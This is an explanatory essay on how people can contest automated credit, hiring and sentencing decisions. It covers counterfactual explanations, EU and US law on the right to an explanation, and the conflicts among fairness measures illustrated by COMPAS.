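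An explanation would lead Ben to the false entry only by luck, because the lender could truthfully tell him instead that he would have been approved with 2,000 euros more a month or five more years in his job. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to have access to the personal data behind the decision and a limited right to run the model on other inputs, which they call what-if access.

### Facts the model never considered

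Ana's file is accurate, but it leaves out her savings. Freiesleben and colleagues call omitted facts overruling evidence if considering them would change the epistemically correct decision. Here, the probability of repayment is below the threshold given X, but above it given both X and the additional facts, E. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and she produces early drafts, handwritten notes or the version history of her essay.

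This is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively wrong, since nobody can observe in advance whether Ana will repay. It will not help every applicant who would have repaid, such as one who has nothing in her favour today but wins the lottery next year.

The argument for listening to Ana is that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap formulated in 1947 as the principle of total evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues support this principle with a theorem that a lender with perfect statistics will, on average, make no more normatively wrong decisions after taking extra facts into account. The theorem holds when the threshold is 50% but can fail at other thresholds.

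Suppose a lender approves people only if their chance of repaying is above 90%, and 200 applicants look identical to its model. Of these, 184 would repay, which is 92%, so the lender approves them all and makes 16 mistakes. It then learns something that splits them into two groups of 100, with 99 who would repay in the first and 85 in the second. The lender now refuses the whole second group, including the 85 people who would have repaid, and still makes one mistake in the first, so its mistakes rise from 16 to 86.

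The lender is nevertheless better off by its own standards. A lender with a 90% threshold considers one default as bad as refusing nine people who would have repaid. With that weighting, the weighted total of its mistakes falls from 16 × 9 = 144 to 9 + 85 = 94. The lender therefore has a reason to consider new facts, as Freiesleben and colleagues want, but applicants as a group may face more wrongful refusals.

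Overruling evidence is also hard to use. Because the lender never collected data on savings, it can't calculate how much they should add to Ana's score. She has to persuade someone that her savings matter enough to change the decision, and that person will know that applicants only send in facts that help them. Her case is stronger if the model predicts poorly in general or if its prediction for her is very uncertain.

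### Starting a review and winning it

Huang and Grote require less evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. Their definition of contestability requires only a serious possibility of error, which they call the triggering standard because it is enough to start a review. How serious the possibility must be depends on the law or the customs of the field. The stricter overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the decision.

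This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. The applicant who would have been approved had he asked for 38 marks more has given the lender a good reason to check the decision, though he has not shown that he deserves the loan. Four approvals from ten equally good models are also enough for a review. Ben's corrected file should be enough for a reversal, and Ana's savings could be if they persuade the reviewer.

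Huang and Grote examine three ways a decision can go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would reveal each one. The first comes from the real case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests.

| What went wrong | Counterfactual that could help | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on a factor it should not use (Behm) | With a better personality test result, you would have had an interview | Proof that his illness explains the result and does not affect his work |
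| The general pattern does not fit the person (Yaojun) | If you were not vegan, your predicted risk of fatigue would not be high | Knowledge of how his blood condition changes the effect of his diet |
| The data or calculation is wrong (Aisha) | With a debt-to-income ratio below this figure, you would have been approved | To notice that her real ratio is already below it |

Counterfactuals are most useful for the first kind of failure. Sometimes one sentence is enough, such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." Behm needed more evidence, but he had reports from earlier jobs showing that his illness had not affected his work. Another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports. For Yaojun, the counterfactual is useful only with medical knowledge that many patients lack. As with Ben, it is simpler to show Aisha the record.

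Even for discrimination, the person has to receive the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant called Kenji who would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The first change may be smaller by whatever measure the employer uses, but they argue Kenji should be able to rely on the second. It doesn't matter whether race was the main reason, because it should not have made any difference.

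Checking one protected trait at a time can miss discrimination. Suppose a model gives 4 points for being white and 4 for being a man, and a woman who is not white scores 63 but needs 70 to be approved. Changing either trait alone brings her to 67, still a refusal, but changing both brings her to 71. With k traits and one alternative for each, there are 2^k − 1 combinations to check: 3 for two traits, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Traits with several possible values, such as ethnicity, add more. Ruling out this kind of discrimination may therefore take more work than producing a single counterfactual.

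### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. A case worker with legal and technical knowledge would help them choose which ones to test. The number has to be limited because the results can reveal how the model works or expose private information.

Stewart proposes a similar right in more detail and calls it counterfactual interrogation. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it, and could then submit up to 50 altered files. In one example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in a hiring system that requires 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. This would give her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer would have to justify the difference, but it would not automatically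 get her the job. In Huang and Grote's terms, her evidence meets the triggering standard, and the burden moves to the employer.

Companies can object that this would give away their trade secrets. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a model, which is plausible for a forest with up to two million end points but not for Ana's formula. If the lender returned exact scores and she guessed that the formula was a simple sum, she could recover all five numbers from her own score and four queries. A limit on queries therefore protects complicated models better than simple ones, although a lender with a four-term formula may also have less to protect. The lender could reveal less by returning only "approve" or "refuse", or could let a trusted intermediary handle the queries.

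Applicants might use the answers to game the system, and Huang and Grote worry that people who are already privileged would be best at it. Stewart points out that companies could cheat too, by recognising test queries and answering them differently from real applications, much as carmakers cheated in emissions tests. Regulators would have to make unannounced checks and require logs of how the system handled both test queries and real applications.

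Cost is a more general objection. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that lenders would have to train extra models, open up access and respond to whatever evidence applicants send. Training is probably the smallest of these problems. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that measuring disagreement only requires retraining the model and may be feasible during an audit. Retraining a formula with four inputs takes seconds, but a lender that rents a large language model can't retrain it.

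To gauge the cost of handling requests, Stewart looks at credit report disputes in the United States, which number about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers and cost 5 to 10 dollars each. That would come to 40 to 80 million dollars a year. Evidence like Ana's savings would cost more per case, because somebody has to read and consider it. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that a right to contest is empty without this evidence, and that a deployer who can't support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

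The burden on the individual is harder to remove. Huang and Grote compare a decision subject to a patient with a headache who knows everything about her life but not which part is relevant. Behm might not have suspected that his illness affected his test result. Fifty queries are of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask, and a case worker for every refusal would be expensive. Stewart suggests a standard set of tests that runs automatically on request, with publicly funded help for difficult cases. The set would need 10 to 15 queries, and 15 are just enough to test every combination of changes to four traits if each trait has one alternative. With six or more traits, the combinations would exceed the whole allowance of 50.

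Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the right answer. A lender wants customers who repay, so it gains something by correcting Ben's file, but it gains much less by helping Ana show that its postcode list is indefensible. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate in those cases. Huang and Grote assume opposed interests from the start, so they want the applicant to choose the queries.

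Another drawback of relying on the lender's own standards is that applicants have no epistemic ground for contesting those standards. If the lender raises its threshold from 70 points to 80, Ben's corrected score of 75 no longer gets him a loan. He could argue that the new threshold refuses too many people who would repay, but that would be an ethical objection to the lender's policy, and this account deliberately excludes ethical objections.

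### Challenging a decision without seeing the model

Ben doesn't need to see inside the model to gather the evidence he needs. This supports Walmsley's (2020) suggestion, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, that when nobody can explain how a system works, the ability to challenge its outputs may be an acceptable substitute. A person can argue that a decision is wrong or unfair without knowing how it was made.

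Walmsley describes three ways to let people contest automated decisions. A person can review the system's recommendation along with other evidence, as a judge might consider a risk score together with the defendant's objections. Developers can ask users during design whether the system seems accurate and fair. And a system that learns from feedback can use a successful challenge as evidence of a mistake, much as a music service uses a listener's dislikes.

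The third method is the least convincing for loans. Walmsley notes that a listener and a music service want roughly the same thing, while a defendant will always want a lower risk score. If a lender's system learned from every complaint, it would learn which applicants tend to complain. Learning only from complaints that a reviewer upheld would be safer, but the system would then depend on the reviewer's judgement, and Walmsley warns that human reviewers can introduce their own biases.

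The suggestion is right about visible internals, but a challenge still needs evidence. If Ben could appeal but not see his file, he could tell the reviewer only that he disagreed. In four of the legal cases Stewart collected, people had received a detailed explanation but had no other access to evidence, and all four lost. Four cases coded by one researcher can't prove much, but they fit the argument that a right of reply is of little use without evidence.

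Walmsley also observes that bias is harder to confirm in a single decision than across many, because a deployer can usually find a plausible reason for one refusal. So challenges to single decisions will work better against errors like Ben's than against rules like the postcode deduction.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is a mistake to wait for individual challenges. Its framework, drawn from a review of earlier research, lists five system features and six development practices that make a system open to challenge throughout its life. The features are built-in safeguards, controls that let people correct or override decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The practices begin before development with an assessment of possible harms and continue after deployment with monitoring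 and outside oversight.

One safeguard is a second automated system, run by someone else, that checks each decision and sends disagreements to a human reviewer. Ana's lender could use it to find these disagreements before any applicant complained. Alfrink and colleagues add that the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and more information than the machine supplied. A loan officer who sees only a score of 63 can do little more than confirm the decision.

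They also give more attention than the other accounts to people who can't fight a case alone. Third parties could represent them, groups could appeal together, and published appeals would let people compare their treatment and find others in the same position. Trusted intermediaries could examine confidential models on their behalf. People likely to be affected could also take part in arguments over data and design before the system is used. In Ana's district, residents could have objected to the postcode list before anyone was refused a loan because of it.

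This broader approach deals with decisions that no individual appeal would change. Alfrink and colleagues present the framework as preliminary and leave testing it to later work. They also don't say how much evidence should reverse a particular refusal, which is what Ana and Ben most need to know.

### A correct decision can still be unjust

The postcode deduction shows the limit of the lender's own standards. If people in Ana's district default more often after decades of expensive credit, the lower probability of repayment is real. Her file is accurate, and equally good models trained on the same histories may all produce a refusal. A reviewer might make an exception because of her savings, but the deduction would remain for her neighbours. Refusing them could be epistemically correct by the definition d(x).

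Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that data can reflect discrimination in society, so a decision that follows correctly from the data may not be an acceptable standard. Removing a protected characteristic from the model often does not solve this, because other inputs act as proxies. They leave these objections to research on fairness. An applicant who wants to raise them has to challenge the standard itself, which she cannot do by proving that the lender misapplied it to her.

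## What the law requires an affected person to be told

Ben needs to see his file, and Ana needs to know how her postcode affected her score. In the European Union, their rights to this information come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Courts in every member state must follow the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in interpreting the GDPR. Its leading case on explaining automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

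### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. The customer, called CK in the judgment, complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret. It had told her that certain sociodemographic data had "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not let her understand how her score was produced.

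CK had won, but the company sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. She sued again. This time the court appointed an expert, who said she needed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different entries received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

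The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received suggested her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

### Reasons for the person and secrets for the court

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22(3) lets them ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their right to contest, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. It therefore read Article 15(1)(h) as containing a right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Scholars had long disputed whether this right existed, partly because the GDPR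 mentions an explanation only in its preamble.

The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied". The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

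The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For Ana, either the sentence about her postcode or the one about her income would do this. The Court did not say who chooses between them. Ana can argue that she is entitled to both, because the Court requires an account of the data the company used, and a letter about income alone would leave out the postcode.

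Ana's lender is free to send her its formula with her entries filled in, and that would explain why she was refused better than most letters do. The lender might cite the judgment as a reason to withhold the formula, because the Court said that companies need not always disclose the full algorithm. But the Court objected to formulas that people can't follow, and the one used for Ana has four terms.

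The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access to information if that would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. In effect, the person is entitled to an interpretable output, and the authority or court can examine the internals.

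Under this arrangement, CK has no general right to verify the explanation herself. When the Vienna court asked whether she had one, the CJEU answered that she could check her personal data under a separate part of Article 15, and that the company had to explain any difference between the favourable result it had sent her and the assessment it had actually used. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. CK therefore depends on an authority or court that is willing to compare the explanation with the model.

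She also needs patience, since the Luxembourg judgment came more than five years after her first victory in court. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two Means to an End Goal* that courts can't hear a challenge from everyone who has a right to bring one. Much therefore depends on what deployers and regulators do outside court.

### When a score counts as a decision

CK's rights applied because Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The credit bureau SCHUFA argued that it only calculates scores and that its customers make the decisions, after a woman who had been refused by a lender asked for the basis of her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

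The CJEU (2023) ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would be entitled to an explanation only from the bank, which generally lacks the information, and not from the bureau, which has it.

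The ruling also restricts scoring itself. Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court left the German judges to decide whether their national law authorised SCHUFA's scores. That law, as quoted in the judgment, bans the use of scores based only on address data. If a score combines address data with other facts, the person must receive notice before the calculation. The ban would not cover Ana's formula, because it also counts other facts, but she would have learned about the postcode from the notice before she was refused.

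A lender can still stay outside Article 22 if its staff use their own judgment. Under EU data protection guidelines, having an employee routinely approve whatever the system recommends is not enough. If Ana's loan officer weighs the 63 points against her bank statements and then refuses her, she may lose her right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), but she would keep her right to see her data.

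### What the GDPR gives beyond an explanation

The GDPR gives people a right to see their data that is separate from any right to an explanation, so they can get some evidence that no explanation contains. This works well for Ben, who can demand a copy of his data, find the wrongly recorded missed payment and have it corrected. If the decision was fully automated, he can then contest it and ask for a person to review it.

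The GDPR lets Ana put forward facts the model never considered, such as her savings, but Article 22(3) doesn't say how much weight the reviewer must give them. The text doesn't require the lender to train other models to see whether equally accurate ones would have approved her, or to let her run her own what-if queries. The Vienna court had suggested that information is meaningful only if it lets someone contest a decision in a "real, profound and promising way". The CJEU said "effectively", which leaves room for a later court to demand more, but Ana has no existing right to comparisons with other models or to what-if queries.

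In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. Under the draft, a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering the draft and that more negotiations were likely.

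The draft keeps the right to contest, but another of its changes may matter more to someone gathering evidence. It would let a company refuse a request for data if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Ana's lender might argue that she wanted her file only to build a case against it. She could reply that, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, one purpose of access is to help people contest decisions.

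### Two American cases about secret scores

American courts have considered secret scores under a different rule, the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds public bodies but not private lenders. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin judge's use of COMPAS at his sentencing. The tool had rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of the scores because its developer kept the weights secret.

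The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge. It reasoned that Loomis could check the public records and his own answers to the questionnaire, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it limited how judges may use such scores and required future reports to include written warnings, including one that the method of weighting the factors is secret. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reads the case as accepting an unexplained tool when the decision has a separate rationale.

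By checking the entries, Loomis could have found a mistake like the one in Ben's file. But without the weights, he could not have shown whether correcting it would lower his risk score. Judges learned from the warning that information was missing, but the warning did not include that information.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers had more success. The school district used scores from a private company's software, EVAAS, to decide which teachers to dismiss. The software estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results by comparison with other teachers. The company treated its algorithms and code as trade secrets, and the district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their scores. The district would not promptly correct even known errors, because recalculating one score could change everyone else's.

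A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that the scores threatening their jobs were right. He dismissed their other constitutional claims. He reasoned that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop the body from using it that way, so he did not order the company to reveal its secrets. The parties settled later in 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores could not be independently verified.

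The teachers could not have checked their scores with the kind of explanation CK won. A teacher might understand "Your pupils improved less than expected", but the expected figure depends on thousands of other pupils' results and on the code that processed them. Only an expert with the code and everyone's data could recalculate it. Someone who suspects that the stated reason is false would also need such an expert, as in CK's case, where the company's information contradicted its own assessment.

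A readable reason is more useful when the person can compare it with something she already knows. Ben knows whether he missed a payment, and Ana knows where she lives. The code would add little, but they need a rerun of the decision to prove how much an entry or a postcode counted.

### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act already applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. If an affected person asks, a deployer that bases a decision on a high-risk AI system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers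 decisions that a human makes with the system's help, so it would still apply if Ana's loan officer read her bank statements.

Formally, this right has applied since 2 August 2026, although the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, the Act applies from that date except for the parts listed. The exceptions include Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

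In practice, it gives hardly anyone a right yet. Article 111(2), whose amended text is also in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, covers high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the high-risk rules begin. Under this article, "this Regulation" applies to the systems' operators, including deployers, only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date. Every Annex III system in use today falls into this group. The rule that classifies these systems as high-risk is also in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027.

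A claimant could answer that the exemption is meant to spare companies from redesigning and recertifying their products, and that a letter of explanation requires neither. The amendment's preamble does mainly discuss providers, the companies that develop these systems. But the deployer has the stronger argument, because the article itself refers to operators and to the whole Regulation.

Commentators give different impressions of when Article 86 comes into force. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date as 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also stresses that the general date has not moved, but notes that older systems are usually exempt from the high-risk obligations unless their design changes. Kowalski presents the August date as the start of other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine,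 and doesn't discuss Article 86. None of these accounts works out how the article interacts with the exemption for older systems.

The exemption could last a long time. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030, but a private lender that leaves its system's design unchanged has no deadline. According to the amendment's preamble, a developer can keep selling the same model after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements if it sold the first copy before then.

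For loans, Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't apply, because other EU law already provides the right. Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, applicants can ask for a clear explanation of an assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Member states have had to apply their national rules under the directive since 20 November 2026. Górski's conclusion may go slightly too far, since Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that the right exists elsewhere, so it could still fill gaps. But the directive is more useful to Ana for now. It covers her if the assessment involved automated processing, even if a loan officer made the final decision, and it also lets her ask for a human review.

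The directive also requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Ana can argue that her neighbours' defaults are not her circumstances. The lender will say that those defaults help predict whether she repays, and the directive doesn't settle who is right.

### Notices in the United States and the United Kingdom

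For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the scoring system actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, but doesn't have to explain the connection.

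The commentary also limits the choice of reference group. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Any other method must give substantially similar results. Compared with all applicants, Ana loses most through her postcode, so her lender could not avoid naming it by comparing her only with her neighbours.

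The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice could list only "postcode" and "length of employment", and she would not learn that the postcode took 10 points off her score. Regulation B also gives her no right to a human review. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

California's privacy regulator has adopted broader rules for automated technology that fully or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. People will be able to ask about the system's logic and the outcome in their own case, although businesses may withhold trade secrets. They will also be able to opt out in some situations, but a business need not offer this if it lets them appeal to a human who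 can overturn the decision. The rules may not help Ana, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy statute, including much of what banks hold.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further. As passed, it would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how much the AI system contributed, and what data it used and their sources. It would also have let people correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so the original text may not reflect deployers' current duties.

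The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Since February 2026, organisations have been freer to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, although tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when interpreting that right, but the judgment does not bind them.

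The table shows what Ana could probably obtain under the laws that now apply to loans, assuming her lender's system made the decision by itself.

| Law | That her postcode counted | That it cost her 10 points | Her recorded data | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes | Uncertain | Through the GDPR | Yes |
| UK law | Probably | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
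| US federal law | Yes, as a principal reason | No | Her credit report | No |

### Whether the law needs justification instead

Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to demand. Methods such as LIME and SHAP serve developers who want to find bugs and improve models. Lawyers who tried the output of such tools were unsure how to interpret it. A lender that copies a list of weights into a letter may formally comply with the law, but it gives the applicant nothing she can use. In Górski's view, even the full source code and training data would not help her without an explanation of how they relate to her case.

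The argument rests on a philosophical distinction between how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a record of the neurons that fired during the trial. A judge also can't just say that an expert witness decided the case. Górski thinks a bank, likewise, should not be able to say that a score decided the outcome, and should set out the facts, the legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that leads to a refusal.

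This would help Ana with the part of her complaint that an explanation doesn't address. Once she knows that she was refused the loan because of her postcode, she wants to know why the lender thinks it is allowed to count her neighbours' defaults against her. The lender would have to commit to an answer, and she could dispute it under the Consumer Credit Directive's rule on relevant information.

But a justification is safe to rely on only if it is also faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reasons for the decision. A higher court can overturn a judgment because its written reasons are bad, whatever the judge was privately thinking, but a lender's decision does not depend in the same way on the reasons in its letter. Górski suggests that language models could one day draft these justifications from case data and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to reduce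 errors, though the reasons that language models give can also be unfaithful.

EU law doesn't allow lenders to replace explanation with justification, since the CJEU requires them to describe what they "actually applied". Górski doesn't discuss that judgment, but cites earlier rulings in which courts in Amsterdam and Austria accepted the general weights of a system as sufficient and didn't require reasons for the individual result. The CJEU has since recognised a right to an explanation of one's own result, which is hard to reconcile with those rulings. Despite its title, the paper asks for a legal justification in addition to the technical explanation. On that reading, Ana's lender would first have to tell her truthfully that the postcode made the difference, and then justify using it.

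## Why bias against a group does not show in one person's explanation

Suppose Ana's lender publishes its formula, tells every refused applicant truthfully what made the difference, and gives its reasons for using the postcode list. Ana still couldn't tell whether the list disadvantages one ethnic group more than another. That depends on who applies and where they live, and neither the formula nor her refusal letter contains those facts.

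### The same letters with and without a gap

Suppose two ethnic groups, A and B, have 1,000 applicants each. Before the postcode deduction, 300 people in each group score 80 or more, 400 score 70 to 79, and 300 score below 70. But at every score level, 10% of A and 60% of B live in listed postcodes. The ten-point deduction changes the result only for people who would otherwise score 70 to 79, as Ana would with her 73.

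| Score before the deduction | Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | Approved either way | 300 | 300 |
| 70 to 79, unlisted postcode | Approved | 360 | 160 |
| 70 to 79, listed postcode | Refused because of the deduction | 40 | 240 |
| Under 70 | Refused either way | 300 | 300 |
| Approved in total | | 660 (66%) | 460 (46%) |

Without the deduction, the lender would approve 70% of each group. With it, B's approval rate is 46 ÷ 66 = 0.70 of A's.

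The lender can truthfully write "With a different postcode, you would have been approved" to 280 people, 40 in A and 240 in B. Now suppose that 35% of each group lived in listed postcodes. Using the same formula, the lender would again send this letter to 280 people, but it would approve 56% of each group.

Ethnicity isn't an input to the formula, so changing Ana's ethnicity in a what-if query would never change her score. But postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Of the 700 applicants in listed postcodes, 600 belong to B, and guessing "B" for everyone in a listed postcode and "A" for everyone else would be correct for 75% of all applicants. The lender could correctly say that it treats neighbours alike. It approves 30% of each group in listed postcodes and 70% of each group elsewhere, so the whole gap in their approval rates comes from where the two groups live.

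*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, adopts an existing list of five ways a model can discriminate without anyone intending it: through proxies, the choice of what to predict, the labels on past cases, the way the developer collected those cases, and the choice of inputs. Labels were the problem at a British medical school in the 1980s, which based a program for sorting applications on its earlier admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made those decisions had done so.

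### What it takes to find the pattern

Ana would need many decisions, the group each applicant belongs to, and a standard of comparison.

The number of decisions matters because small samples vary by chance. A lender that treated both groups the same would produce a gap of at least 20 percentage points about one time in five if she collected results from 20 people in each group, and about four times in a thousand if she collected them from 100 in each.

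Records of group membership can be harder to get than records of the decisions. A lender that has never recorded ethnicity can't calculate the table above. Someone would have to ask the applicants for their ethnicity or estimate it from names and addresses, which adds errors.

The standard of comparison is the most contentious of the three. One option is to compare approval rates across groups, but the lender may prefer to compare how often approved borrowers repay. Both comparisons can be accurate and still support different conclusions about the same model.

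### Why fairness measures can conflict

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, the risk tool that Eric Loomis challenged. In 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They then checked who had been charged with a new crime within two years. They also had each person's race, which the sheriff's office had recorded.

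They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their published counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
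| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to get a low score.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased because a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both races, as the last row shows. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looked very different to defendants it had wrongly marked as future criminals.

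Both sides had their arithmetic right. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) explains why the two standards clash. For any group,

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × s

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders who get such a score. Suppose Northpointe improved COMPAS until v and s were both 60% for each race. With the reoffending rates above, the false positive rate would be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect, nobody can equalise all three measures by adjusting the model. Someone has to decide which errors matter most.

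*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the share of high scorers who reoffended. It hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders, so the proportion of each group in the dataset doesn't matter. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, while the company's preferred measure depends more on the correction.

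The reporters found all this without seeing how COMPAS weighs its inputs or being able to run the model on new cases. They could have used published weights to look for the factors behind the gap, but not to determine how often the tool was wrong about each race or which kind of error a court should care about.

Ana's lender could face the same argument. It might show that nine in ten approved borrowers repay in both groups, while residents of her district might show that people in B who would have repaid are more likely to be refused. The residents' claim is harder to prove than ProPublica's, because the lender has no repayment records for applicants it refused.

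### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A comparison with later outcomes can mislead if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what people care about. COMPAS has this problem because whether someone is charged again depends on policing as well as conduct. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that wants to hire good employees and defines them as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do better in every other respect.

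*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case of this in American health care. Hospitals used a commercial model to pick patients for a programme of extra care. The model was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It didn't use race as an input.

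The researchers compared the scores with patients' health records at a large teaching hospital. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral to the programme, black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The health system spent roughly 1,800 dollars a year less on a black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, partly because black patients had poorer access to care. The model's scores reflected this difference in spending as if it were a difference in need.

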